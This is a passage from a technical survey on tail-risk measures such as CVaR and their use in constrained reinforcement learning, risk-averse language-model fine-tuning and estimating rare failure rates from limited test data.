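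Squaring has drawbacks too. The designer has to square the total cost of an episode rather than the cost of each step, because squaring two step costs of 5 and adding the results gives 50, while squaring their total gives 100. Squaring also halves the tail index of a Pareto cost, so a cost with an index of 2 has a finite mean, but its square has an infinite mean.

### How CVaR breaks the independence axiom

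Suppose an agent must choose between a sure cost of 60 and a 1 in 10 chance of a cost of 100. At α = 0.1, the sure cost has the lower CVaR. Now suppose a fair coin is flipped first. The agent faces the choice only if the coin lands heads, and the cost is zero if it lands tails.

| | Sure cost | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR after heads | 60 | 100 |
| CVaR before the toss | 60 | 50 |
| Mean before the toss | 30 | 5 |

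Before the toss, the gamble has only a 5% chance of costing 100, so half of the worst tenth of outcomes cost nothing and the CVaR falls to 50. The coin adds the same chance of no cost to both options but reverses their order, which violates the independence axiom.

An agent that recalculates CVaR as it goes will plan to gamble, then abandon that plan if the coin lands heads. Measured from before the toss, its actual behaviour has a CVaR of 60, worse than the 50 it planned for. *Time Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* gives an example of the same problem. Rudloff, Street and Valladão (2013) propose a way to calculate how much an investor loses through such changes of plan.

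Limits can also become impossible to meet. With a CVaR limit of 55, the gamble is acceptable before the toss, but after heads both options exceed the limit. A limit on expected cost can have this problem too, since the gamble's mean rises from 5 to 10 after heads, but ranking the two options by their means never reverses their order.

One solution is to adjust α as events unfold. After heads, the worst tenth of all the original outcomes corresponds to the worst fifth of those that remain, so an agent that raises α to 0.2 compares 60 with 50 and gambles as planned. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) calls this precommitted CVaR, and *Beyond CVaR* (2025) gives a general rule for updating the risk level. However, *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) notes that the right sequence of levels is hard to derive. Adjusting α also makes the agent's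 choice depend on harms that can no longer happen. An agent that reached the choice through the coin toss gambles, while one that faced the same choice from the start accepts the cost of 60.

### Nested risk measures

A *nested* risk measure avoids the change of plan by working backwards from the last stage. The risk calculated at each stage becomes the cost used to calculate risk at the stage before. In the coin example, nested CVaR assigns 60 to the sure cost and 100 to the gamble, both before and after the toss.

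*Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) defines the consistency this achieves. If two plans cost the same now, and one is never riskier than the other from the next stage on, that plan must not be riskier today. Under standard conditions, only risk measures with this recursive form satisfy this definition.

Nested CVaR can be extremely cautious. Suppose a cost of 100 occurs only if three independent safeguards fail in turn, each with a 1 in 10 chance. The total chance is 1 in 1,000, so ordinary CVaR at α = 0.1 is 1. Nested CVaR is 100, because at each stage the next failure makes up the worst tenth of outcomes. An agent using it would accept a sure cost of 99 to avoid the risk. In a similar example from *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, a nested agent accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5.

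Nested CVaR can also be less cautious than ordinary CVaR. Suppose a fair coin flip leads to a cost of 10 on heads, and on tails to a 1 in 4 chance of a cost of 16 and otherwise no cost. Ordinary CVaR over the worst half of outcomes is 11.5. Nested CVaR at the same level is only 10, because the worst half of outcomes after tails averages 8, which makes heads the worse result of the flip. A limit on nested CVaR therefore does not guarantee the same limit on the CVaR of the whole episode. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) describes nested measures as typically hard to interpret.

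Nesting does have a practical advantage, since an algorithm can find the best plan one stage at a time. *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021) also finds that a nested measure leads to a lower expected cost than an ordinary one in a simple three-stage problem where the agent is still learning the probabilities.

Even so, *Beyond CVaR* points out that some plans with the best nested CVaR may not be consistent. Suppose a coin flip costs the agent 60 on heads, and on tails the agent chooses a cost of 0 or 30. The CVaR at α = 0.1 is 60 either way, so a plan to choose 30 after tails is optimal before the flip but not once tails comes up. Consistency is also a weak test of whether a policy is sensible. For any policy that no other policy uniformly beats, *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) constructs nested measures that make it consistent.

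### Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* that rational people need not maximise expected utility and may also care about "global" properties of a gamble, such as how bad its worst outcome is.

The standard example comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people choose a certain acceptable prize over a gamble with a 10% chance of a better prize, an 89% chance of the acceptable one and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of the better prize to an 11% chance of the acceptable one. No utilities fit both choices. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the first choice requires 11% of the acceptable prize's utility to exceed 10% of the better prize's, and the second requires the opposite.

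Buchak's rule starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by R(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. With R(p) = p, the rule is expected utility. With R(p) = p², a 1 in 10 chance of a cost of 100 has a value of −100 + 0.81 × 100 = −19, the same as a sure cost of 19. R(p) = p² also produces both of Allais's choices if the utilities are 0, 1 and 1.5.

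The rule with R(p) = p², applied directly to costs, is the linear spectral measure from the previous section. CVaR does not qualify because Buchak requires every outcome to have positive weight, as Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, but a weighted average of CVaR and the mean qualifies.

The rule can also make an agent change its plan. With R(p) = p², the agent prefers a sure cost of 15 to the gamble, which is equivalent to a sure cost of 19. If a fair coin first decides whether the agent faces this choice or incurs no cost, the sure option is equivalent to a cost of 11.25 and the gamble to 9.75, so before the toss the agent prefers the gamble.

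*Rational risk-aversion* (2024) agrees that expected utility is too restrictive but objects that Buchak's theory violates *betweenness*, which requires someone who is indifferent between two options to be indifferent between either option and a random choice of the two. CVaR also violates betweenness. At α = 0.1, a sure cost of 60 and a 6% chance of a cost of 100 both have a CVaR of 60, but tossing a coin to choose between them has a CVaR of 72.

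Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that expected utility theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. One way to defend expected utility theory is to redescribe the outcomes, so that losing 100 after refusing a safe option is worse than simply losing 100. For a safety guarantee, the designer would then have to assign each outcome a cost that also depends on what else could have happened.

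### When people disagree about the disutility

Calculating expected disutility requires assigning a number to the worst outcomes. If deaths count equally, the death of everyone alive is about 160 million times as bad as the death of 50 people. People who also count future generations would put the ratio far higher, and a designer may have no authority to choose between these views.

A tail limit lets them postpone part of it. Suppose the chance of a cost above ℓ is at most δ, and M is the disutility of the worst possible outcome. Then

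average disutility ≤ u(ℓ) + δM,

where u(ℓ) is the disutility of a cost of ℓ. People with different values of M can still agree to keep δ at one in a billion. But M still matters for whether that is strict enough, because if M is a trillion times u(ℓ), the second term could be 1,000 times the first.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Expected disutility can also be infinite. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) shows how ordinary statistical uncertainty can cause this.

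If the logarithm of future consumption has a normal distribution with a known mean but an unknown standard deviation, we can estimate the standard deviation from a finite number of observations and average over the remaining uncertainty. This gives a Student-t distribution, which has a heavy tail. With ten observations, it has roughly ten degrees of freedom, and the chance of a fall of more than 10 standard deviations is about 1 in 1.3 million, compared with about 1 in 10²³ under the normal distribution.

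Weitzman then asks how much society would give up today for one extra guaranteed unit of future consumption. Under a standard utility function, an extra unit is worth c^(−η) when consumption is c, where η measures risk aversion. With η = 2, it is worth 100 times as much to a society reduced to a tenth of its present consumption. The expected value of the extra unit is an exponential moment of the fall in log consumption. A heavy tail makes this moment infinite, as it does in the KL bound.

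Weitzman gets a finite answer by setting a floor on consumption, based on how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. For η = 2, valuing civilisation at 100 times yearly consumption per person gives a floor of 1% of present consumption, and valuing it at 1,000 times gives 0.1%. By the *dismal theorem*, for any finite amount of data, the expected value of the extra unit of consumption grows without limit as the assumed value of civilisation grows without limit.

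Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that its conditions are limited. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, sets out several objections:

- *Infinite disutility is unrealistic.* If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth is 1 in 10^1,000,000.
- *Physical limits can bound the uncertainty.* Nordhaus uses ice-core data to limit warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide to about 12 °C. Work by Costello and colleagues shows that such a limit removes the infinity.
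- *The theorem does not compare policies.* If no policy could prevent the worst outcomes, they may not affect which policy is best.
- *Past disasters do not have heavy enough tails.* Nordhaus examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The estimated tail index was 4.22 for all disasters and 2.36 for falls of more than 70%.

For a tail index of 3, Nordhaus calculates that the theorem would need a risk aversion of at least 4, more than people normally show. That threshold is right for infinite expected disutility, but the expected value of an extra unit of consumption becomes infinite once risk aversion reaches the tail index itself. The index is estimated at 2.36 (with a standard error of 0.75), which leaves little margin above Weitzman's risk aversion of 2. The data also cover single countries that could trade with others or receive aid, which the world could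 not do in a global collapse.

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answers that removing the infinity leaves a finite number that depends heavily on how the analyst cuts off the tail. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a fraction y of its present level is y^1.5, and η = 2. If consumption has a floor at 1% of its present level, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is 37. With a floor at 0.1%, it is about 123. Weitzman accepts that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works for most projects, because their exposure to catastrophe is limited.

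Nordhaus suggests a way to check whether the tail dominates a decision. Someone writing a building code could first calculate the safe distance from a fault using only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance per year, then lower the cutoff to 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the distance levels off, the analysis gives a usable answer. If it keeps growing, there is no best distance, and the result depends on where the analyst stops.

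### Does CVaR escape the problem?

If the expected disutility is infinite, its CVaR is infinite too, because CVaR is never smaller than the mean. Rockafellar derives CVaR within a framework that assumes finite variance, which excludes such cases.

CVaR can look safer because designers often apply it to a raw cost, such as the fraction of consumption lost. Nobody can lose more than all their consumption, so the CVaR and the mean of that fraction are both at most 1. Both are finite because the chosen cost is bounded, and that cost counts the loss of the last 1% of consumption the same as the loss of the first 1%.

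A limit on the probability of exceeding a threshold stays finite under any increasing disutility function, because rescaling the disutility changes the threshold's numerical value but not the chance of crossing it. However, the limit ignores how far the harm goes beyond the threshold, and the chance of crossing it can still be very uncertain, as the comparison between the normal and Student-t distributions shows.

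### Frequency–fatality limits in industrial safety

Safety engineers have long used limits of this kind. An *FN-curve* shows how often per year a system is expected to have an accident that kills n or more people. Regulators compare this frequency, F(n), with a limit line,

F(n) ≤ L/n^s for every n,

where L sets the height of the line and s its slope. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* calls a slope of 1 risk neutral. A slope of 2 requires accidents with ten times as many deaths to be 100 times rarer, which some have justified by the public's aversion to large accidents. According to *Tolerability of societal risk criteria*, charts of this type are the most widely used criteria among jurisdictions that explicitly consider risk in dam safety.

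In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (1997), Evans and Verlander object that criterion FN-lines can give unreasonable and inconsistent judgments. The judgment depends only on the point where a system's curve comes closest to the line or exceeds it most. In *F-N Criterion lines*, Høj compares two systems that both just meet a line with a slope of 1. One has a single type of accident and 0.01 expected deaths a year. The other touches the line at every number of deaths up to 1,000 and has 0.075 expected deaths a year. The ratio between them, 7.5, is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/1,000. This sum grows without limit as terms are added, so a line with a slope of 1 and no maximum accident size would allow an infinite expected number of deaths.

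Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, restate the inconsistency with two systems, one with 0.1 accidents a year that each kill 10 people and the other with 0.01 a year that each kill 100. Each exactly meets the limit F(n) ≤ 1/n. If a regulator judges them together and doubles the limit, the combined system reaches at most 55% of it. The operator could then increase the frequency of both kinds of accident by about 80% and still pass. A limit on expected deaths would not have this problem, because expected deaths and their limits both add across systems.

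Evans and Verlander recommend minimising expected disutility instead. Choosing a steep disutility function is also hard. Høj shows that a slope of s corresponds to a disutility proportional to n^s, where n is the number of deaths. If one death counts as 7 million Swiss francs, a slope of 2 adds nearly 7 trillion francs to the direct cost of an accident that kills 1,000 people. A slope of 3 adds about 7,000 trillion francs, over 70 times the world's yearly output. Høj advises modelling the indirect consequences of large accidents explicitly.

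Regulators use risk limits in a way that answers part of the criticism. Risktec describes a framework with an upper limit, above which a risk is unacceptable in all but extraordinary circumstances. Below it, operators must keep reducing the risk until further reductions are impracticable or their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An FN-line used as the upper limit would not need to rank the systems that pass, and the operator of Høj's system with 0.075 expected deaths would still have to justify not reducing them. Under this framework, judging systems separately can still give a different result from judging them together, so a regulator has to decide in advance what counts as one system. An AI developer likewise has to decide whether to set a limit for each deployment or one for all of them together.

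## Training a policy under a tail constraint

Training a policy to meet a CVaR limit is harder than training one to meet a limit on mean cost, because an episode's CVaR is not the sum of its steps' CVaRs and most of the episodes a learner samples lie outside the tail.

### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

In 2000, R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev showed how to calculate CVaR without first finding the tail:

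CVaR = min over η of [η + (1/α) · E[(C − η)₊]].

Here η is a threshold, and (C − η)₊ is the amount by which an episode's cost exceeds it, or zero if the cost is lower. Kim and Oh give the formula in this form, while papers that maximise reward use the equivalent formula for the lower tail of the reward distribution.

Suppose ten sampled episodes have costs of 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 10, 30 and 80, and α is 0.2. The worst fifth is the two episodes with costs of 30 and 80, so the CVaR is their mean, 55.

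| Threshold η | Total excess over η | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 136 | 0 + 5 × 13.6 = 68 |
| 4 | 110 | 4 + 5 × 11 = 59 |
| 10 | 90 | 10 + 5 × 9 = 55 |
| 20 | 70 | 20 + 5 × 7 = 55 |
| 30 | 50 | 30 + 5 × 5 = 55 |
| 50 | 30 | 50 + 5 × 3 = 65 |
| 80 | 0 | 80 + 0 = 80 |

Raising η by 1 adds 1 to the first term and lowers the second by the share of episodes that cost more than η, divided by α. The two changes cancel when exactly a fifth of the episodes cost more than η, which is true for any η between 10 and 30. The VaR, which is 10 here, is always one of the best values of η.

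With η = 0, the formula gives the mean divided by α, which is the upper bound on CVaR from earlier sections. Every other threshold also gives a value at or above the CVaR, so a badly chosen threshold can only make the constraint stricter than intended, provided the average excess is accurate.

For a fixed threshold, the learner only has to control an average, so ordinary reinforcement learning applies. However, the excess over the threshold depends on the whole episode's total. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes the usual solution, which adds the running total to what the policy observes and gives the learner a signal only at the end of the episode. Such a sparse signal makes it hard to tell which actions mattered. Many algorithms instead train policies that see only the current state, although the best policy for CVaR generally depends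 on the past.

### Learning from the worst episodes

A simpler method runs a batch of N episodes and learns only from the worst. With v as the batch's estimated VaR, it estimates how the CVaR changes with the policy's parameters as

(1/(αN)) · Σ (Cᵢ − v)₊ · Σ ∇ log π(action | state),

where the outer sum covers the episodes and the inner sum covers the steps of each one. The learner then makes the actions in the costly episodes less likely, in proportion to their excess cost. In the example above, the episodes that cost 30 and 80 get weights of 10 and 35, and the other eight get zero.

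Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) point out in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that α is commonly set between 0.01 and 0.05, so the learner discards 95% to 99% of its episodes.

They also describe a problem they call "blindness to success", using the original version of the guarded maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the goal and loses one point per step, up to 32. The short route has a 20% chance of a guard who takes away 32 points on average, so the long route scores better in the worst 5% of episodes. But an untrained agent mostly wanders, so an episode in which it completes the long route is not among the worst 5%, and the learner discards it.

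Learning can even stop completely. If more than a fraction α of episodes tie for the worst outcome, none of them is worse than the VaR, so every weight is zero and the policy doesn't change. In the maze, 90% of a standard learner's episodes reached neither the goal nor the guard, and all of these had the same low return. Greenberg and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of outcomes tie for the worst, a learner with α = 0.05 and 400 episodes per batch has less than a 1 in 10 million chance of escaping this stall within a million updates.

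This matters for the catastrophe cost in the first section, which is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. An early policy that causes a catastrophe in more than a fraction α of its episodes would have a CVaR of 1, and there would be no gradient to improve it.

Greenberg and colleagues propose two remedies. The learner can start with α = 1, so that it learns from successful episodes too, and lower α gradually to the target. It can also train more often in dangerous conditions, such as the riskiest hours for driving, and reweight the episodes to correct for this. If it could sample only tail episodes, the variance of the gradient would fall at least in proportion to α, which would make up for the waste. The second remedy requires control over the training conditions and cannot produce a danger that the simulator does not contain.

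Luo and Delage use the ordinary episodes instead. CVaR equals the average of the VaRs for all tail fractions up to α, and an algorithm can learn a VaR one step at a time from all its data. They therefore train partly on the usual gradient and partly on these VaRs, which leaves the objective unchanged. They also describe return capping, which reduces any return above the VaR to the VaR itself, so the learner can still use a successful episode to learn how to reach that threshold.

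### Critics that predict the tail

An ordinary cost *critic* is a network that predicts the average future cost of an action, while a quantile critic predicts percentiles of the future cost. To learn the 90th percentile, training penalises an underestimate nine times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, so the best prediction is the level that the cost exceeds one time in ten. Averaging the predictions from the 90th percentile upwards gives the CVaR for the worst tenth, and the policy is trained to maximise predicted reward minus a multiplier times this CVaR. Every stored step helps train the critic, including steps from harmless episodes.

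Some earlier algorithms predicted only the mean and variance of total cost. Kim and Oh assume that total cost has a normal distribution, which makes its CVaR the mean plus a fixed number of standard deviations. For policy C, which loses 10 million one time in a million, the standard deviation is about 10,000. The normal formula gives a CVaR of about 20,600 for the worst 5% of outcomes, but the true value is 200. For the worst one in a million, it gives about 49,500, but the true value is 10 million.

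Quantile critics avoid that assumption, but small errors matter more as α shrinks. Keswani and colleagues prove that if the critic's root-mean-square error across all percentiles is δ, its CVaR is wrong by at most δ/√α. An error of 5 allows the CVaR to be off by about 16 at α = 0.1, by 50 at α = 0.01 and by 5,000 at α = 10⁻⁶. Nobody can measure δ directly, because it includes errors at percentiles the training data may never have reached.

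WCSAC, an older tail-constrained learner, often got stuck in the guarded maze. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that it overestimated the cost of the long route and so never explored it properly. Their 2025 algorithm, ORAC, extends WCSAC to address this poor exploration.

ORAC trains two to five cost critics from different starting points. While gathering data, it assumes a lower cost and a higher reward than the average predictions, which leads it to favour actions on which the critics disagree. The final policy does not use these optimistic assumptions. When the chance of a guard was 15%, ORAC found the long route in all ten runs, compared with six for WCSAC. When the chance was 10%, ORAC found it in eight runs and WCSAC in three.

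ORAC's advantage was smaller elsewhere. On the PointGoal1 navigation task, where the average cost of the worst quarter of episodes was limited to 10, ORAC had a return of 32.8 and a tail cost of 10.0, compared with 32.1 and 10.6 for WCSAC. In the building simulation, both kept the CVaR for the worst 5% under the limit of 720. ORAC had a CVaR of 703 and a reward of −1,299, compared with 700 and −1,418 for WCSAC. The mean-constrained learner had a higher reward, −606, but even its average cost exceeded the limit.

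ORAC does not guarantee safety during training. It is designed to try actions whose cost is uncertain, which is acceptable in a simulator but could be disastrous in a real plant.

### A multiplier driven by observed CVaR

WCSAC sets its multiplier, λ, from its critic's estimate of the tail. If the critic underestimates the tail early in training, the penalty stays too weak. Safe Langevin SAC, the 2026 algorithm from Keswani and colleagues, keeps the usual update rule but replaces the mean cost with the observed CVaR of recent episodes. With a limit of 25 and a step size of 0.01, the mean rule lowers λ by 0.15 per update for policy B, which has a cost of 100 one time in ten. The policy's CVaR for the worst tenth is 100, so the new rule raises λ by 0.75.

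Policy C has the same CVaR for the worst tenth, but a window of 100 recent episodes would contain its loss only about one time in 10,000. In all other windows, the observed CVaR is zero and λ falls by 0.25. Using observed costs prevents a faulty critic from distorting the multiplier, but it also means the multiplier cannot respond to a loss that has not happened yet.

The policy still relies on a quantile critic for its CVaR estimates. "Langevin" refers to random noise that the algorithm adds when training the reward critics so that they learn different predictions. The same noise made the cost critic's percentiles unreliable, so Keswani and colleagues trained the cost critic without it.

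On ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25, Safe Langevin SAC had the lowest mean cost in seven, including a tie with WCSAC, and its mean cost was under the limit in all ten. Mean cost is weak evidence about the tail. In separate tests, a smaller α reduced the average cost during training while returns stayed competitive, but the smallest α tested was 0.2. In a driving simulator with a limit of 0.1, where each collision or departure from the road incurs a cost of 1, every algorithm exceeded the limit. Keswani and colleagues attribute this to unavoidable randomness in the traffic. If no policy can meet the limit, the update rule keeps raising λ for as long as training continues.

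At each update, Kim and Oh's algorithm looks for the best nearby policy whose estimated CVaR is within the limit. If there is none, it just reduces the CVaR. Because the algorithm has no multiplier, it avoids the excessive caution that a high multiplier can cause after early violations, but it relies on their assumption that costs are normally distributed.

### Language models trained on their worst answers

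*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) applied the worst-episode method to RLHF. Training begins with every answer in the batch and gradually narrows to the lowest-scoring ones, following the schedule from Greenberg and colleagues. The model, GPT-2, had to continue film reviews in a positive tone and other texts without toxicity. The table shows average scores on the worst prompts, where higher is better.

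| Task | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse version |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Online comments (Jigsaw) | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Web text (RealToxicityPrompts) | 2.56 | 2.83 |

Across three training runs, the gains on both toxicity tasks were much larger than the variation between runs. The gain on film reviews is less certain, because the standard deviations were 0.37 and 0.51. The risk-averse model also predicted ordinary positive reviews slightly less well, which suggests a small loss of fluency.

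The "tail" in these results consists of the most negative or toxic prompts. The scores therefore show better behaviour on hard prompts, but they do not measure how often an ordinary prompt leads to a terrible answer.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model that takes α as an input, so an operator can adjust how cautious the model is without retraining it. A small network predicts the threshold η in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula for each prompt and α. The model also uses α to mix five sets of adjustments to its attention layers, and these adjustments add about 1% to its size.

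The main tests used Pythia-70M, a very small language model. It trained with α at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the researchers tested it at the levels in between. On a task about avoiding harmful answers, the CVaR scores were as follows (higher is safer):

| Model | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model that takes α as an input | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |
| A separate model for each α | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
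| One model trained at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| One model trained at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |

The adjustable model nearly matched the separate models, and both approaches did far better in the tail than a model trained at α = 0.9. But the cautious model trained at α = 0.1 did almost as well at every level, with differences well within the standard deviations of about 0.2, so a designer could train just that one model for this task.

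Liu and colleagues calculate the CVaR over answers to each prompt and then average over prompts. That average can hide a rare disaster, because if one prompt in 10,000 always produces a catastrophic answer, its cost gets a weight of only 1 in 10,000, however small α is. Liu and colleagues leave open how to choose α. They recommend that operators in high-stakes fields restrict users to a tested range of α, since anyone who can raise it can make the model less careful.

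### Training with stochastic dominance

Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), a method by Chittepu and colleagues, pools the costs of answers to all prompts. The weighted improvements over the reference model must reach a required total, and a multiplier balances reward against this requirement.

The reference model was Qwen2.5-3B, trained to follow instructions. The reward and cost models were trained on human comparisons of answers. RAD had to improve on the reference by 10 points. Safe RLHF, the mean-constrained baseline, had to bring the average cost down to −10, an equivalent demand because the reference's average was about zero.

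During training, an answer earns a bonus for every percentile that its cost does not exceed. The CVaR version gives weight only to percentiles from the 90th up, so all answers below the 90th earn the same bonus, and the constraint does not reward making them safer. Consistent with this, the CVaR version reduced the average cost, relative to the reference model, about 8% less than Safe RLHF did, although its worst tenth of answers was better.

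The cost model classified 97% of the tail-constrained policy's answers as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the reference model. The reward model scored the policy's answers as less helpful than Safe RLHF's. The policy's small lead over Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a separate set of adversarial prompts, was within the variation between training runs.

Two versions whose weights rise smoothly towards the worst answers did better on HarmBench. The first beat Safe RLHF in 30.4% of comparisons and lost in 20.7%, while the second won 28.0% and lost 19.9%. Both were about as helpful as Safe RLHF. The first, which had the larger margin, gives the very worst answer only three times the average weight, compared with ten times under CVaR, so its success is evidence about fairly common harm but little evidence about one-in-a-million disasters.

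### How to recognise failed training

A policy can meet a tail limit by doing very little. On PointGoal1, Keswani and colleagues measured a mean cost of 3.2 for WCSAC, the lowest of the six algorithms in their main comparison, but its return was 5.5, while the best was 22.8. WCSAC would look best on cost alone, so designers should report the return next to the tail cost and compare both with a policy that does nothing. For a language model, the equivalent baseline is a model that refuses every request.

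When a learner is blind to success, by contrast, its CVaR stops improving, many episodes in its tail have identical costs, and its gradients are close to zero. Temporarily raising α shows whether the learner was discarding successes in the batch. A stronger penalty does not always help. In Tetteh and Fleming's failed navigation runs, returns collapsed while tail costs stayed high.

Training figures may miss the most serious failure, because language-model experiments measure the tail of a learned cost score, which may be a poor measure of extreme harm. RAD's cost model is trained on pairs of answers, on the assumption that annotators judge one answer more harmful than the other with probability 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the gap between the two answers' scores. A gap of 10 implies 99.995% agreement, so comparisons can barely distinguish it from a gap of 1,000. If annotators always rate instructions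 for a biological weapon as worse than an insult, the model can fit their choices with a gap of 10. CVaR then averages the two scores as if they measured the amount of harm.

If the comparisons contain no catastrophic answers, the cost model's score for one is an extrapolation. The toxicity scores in Liu and colleagues' experiments are also probabilities, so no answer can count for more than 1. Generating more answers would give a more precise estimate of the tail of such a score, but it would not make the score a better measure of harm.

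Liu and colleagues suggest having people score several answers to each prompt and averaging the worst scores. That would catch errors in the cost model, but only on answers the language model wrote. A designer can also write examples of the worst harms and check that the cost model scores them far above ordinary bad answers.

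## Estimating the tail from limited data

Even if a cost function measures harm correctly, a designer has to estimate how often large costs occur. Tests rarely include the worst events, so the estimate has to rest on tests in which nothing went wrong, on a few bad episodes, or on extrapolation.

### What a clean test record can certify

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of no failures, (1 − p)^n, falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A system with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of no failures, so when none are observed, 3/n is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this formula to surgeons who have seen no complications in more than 30 patients.

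| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

A system needs to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. For a 95% chance of no failures in three million trials, its failure rate must be at most about 1 in 60 million.

A limit on the failure rate gives a limit on expected cost only if the size of the loss is known. After 1,000 clean episodes, a loss of 10 million could still have a probability of 0.3%, so the expected cost could be as high as 30,000 per episode.

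*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) describes a way to test ordinary software with fewer trials. If a proof covers all but a small region of the possible inputs, only that region needs testing. Suppose one input in a million falls in that region. To show that the whole program fails at most once in a billion runs, testers then only need to show that it fails at most once in 1,000 runs inside the region. That takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, instead of three billion.

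*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* argues that the 3/n rule becomes too pessimistic when people combine several limits. If ten subsystems each pass 3,000 independent trials, the rule gives each a 95% upper limit of 0.1% on its failure rate, and adding the limits gives 1%. But the chance of no failures in all 30,000 trials depends on the sum of the ten failure rates, and it falls to 5% when that sum is only 0.1%, so the 95% limit on the sum is also 0.1%.

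Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies similar reasoning to safety benchmarks for language models. AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a clean result puts the harm rate below about 0.6% but is weak evidence about rarer harm. Someone who thought harm rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 equally likely would still give the higher rate a 43% chance after a clean result.

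Kaur also shows that a more discriminating test needs far fewer trials. Suppose a team of attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attack then lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine, about as much as 4,400 clean benchmark prompts would in the comparison above. Such a test helps distinguish safe models from unsafe ones, but it does not measure how often harm will occur in ordinary use.

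### How many episodes a CVaR estimate needs

The usual estimate of CVaR averages the costliest αn of n episodes. With 10,000 episodes and α = 0.001, that is only ten episodes, and under a heavy tail they may leave out most of the risk. For a Pareto cost with a tail index of 1.1, the worst 1 in 10,000 outcomes account for about 66% of the CVaR at α = 0.01, compared with 10% for an index of 2. A sample of 1,000 episodes has a 90% chance of containing none of these outcomes, so with an index of 1.1 the estimate will usually be too low.

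Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019), in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*, bound the chance of a large error. For heavy tails, they assume that the average of cost^p is finite, and below a known limit, for some p above 1 and at most 2. A Pareto cost meets this condition if its tail index is above p. The chance that the estimate is wrong by more than ε is then at most

8 · exp(−c · n · (αε)^(p/(p−1))),

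where c is a constant that depends on the cost distribution. If c stays the same, the number of episodes needed grows as follows.

| Value of p | To halve the error | To make α ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times as many | 100 times as many |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 1.1 | 2,048 times | 100 billion times |

For light-tailed costs, the bound on small errors has the same form as for p = 2.

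The estimator for heavy tails ignores any cost above a cut-off that rises as the sample grows. This stops a single huge value from dominating the average, but it also makes the estimate too low. *Distribution oblivious, risk-aware algorithms for multi-armed bandits with unbounded rewards* (2019) shows that a cut-off at b lowers CVaR by at most B/(αb^(p−1)), where B is the limit on the average of cost^p. With B = 100, α = 0.01 and p = 2, a cut-off of 10,000 lowers CVaR by at most 1. With p = 1.5, the same guarantee requires a cut-off of 100 million.

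These bounds still require judgment about the tail. Test results alone cannot settle whether the condition holds, just as they cannot settle whether the mean is infinite. The constant c is also usually unknown, and Troop, Godin and Yu (2021), in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*, consider bounds with such constants impractical for that reason.

### Extrapolating with extreme value theory

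Extreme value theory uses moderately bad outcomes to estimate the frequency of worse ones. It rests on a theorem that, for nearly all common distributions, the amounts by which costs exceed a high threshold approximately follow a *generalised Pareto distribution*. The method has three steps:

1. Choose a threshold u, and keep the k costs out of n that exceed it.
2. Fit the distribution to the excesses (each cost minus u). It has a scale σ and a shape ξ, and the chance that an excess is larger than y is (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ). Software finds the σ and ξ that make the observed excesses most likely.
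3. Use the fitted curve to calculate VaR and CVaR for a tail fraction α smaller than k/n:

VaR = u + (σ/ξ) · [(k/(αn))^ξ − 1]

CVaR = (VaR + σ − ξu) / (1 − ξ).

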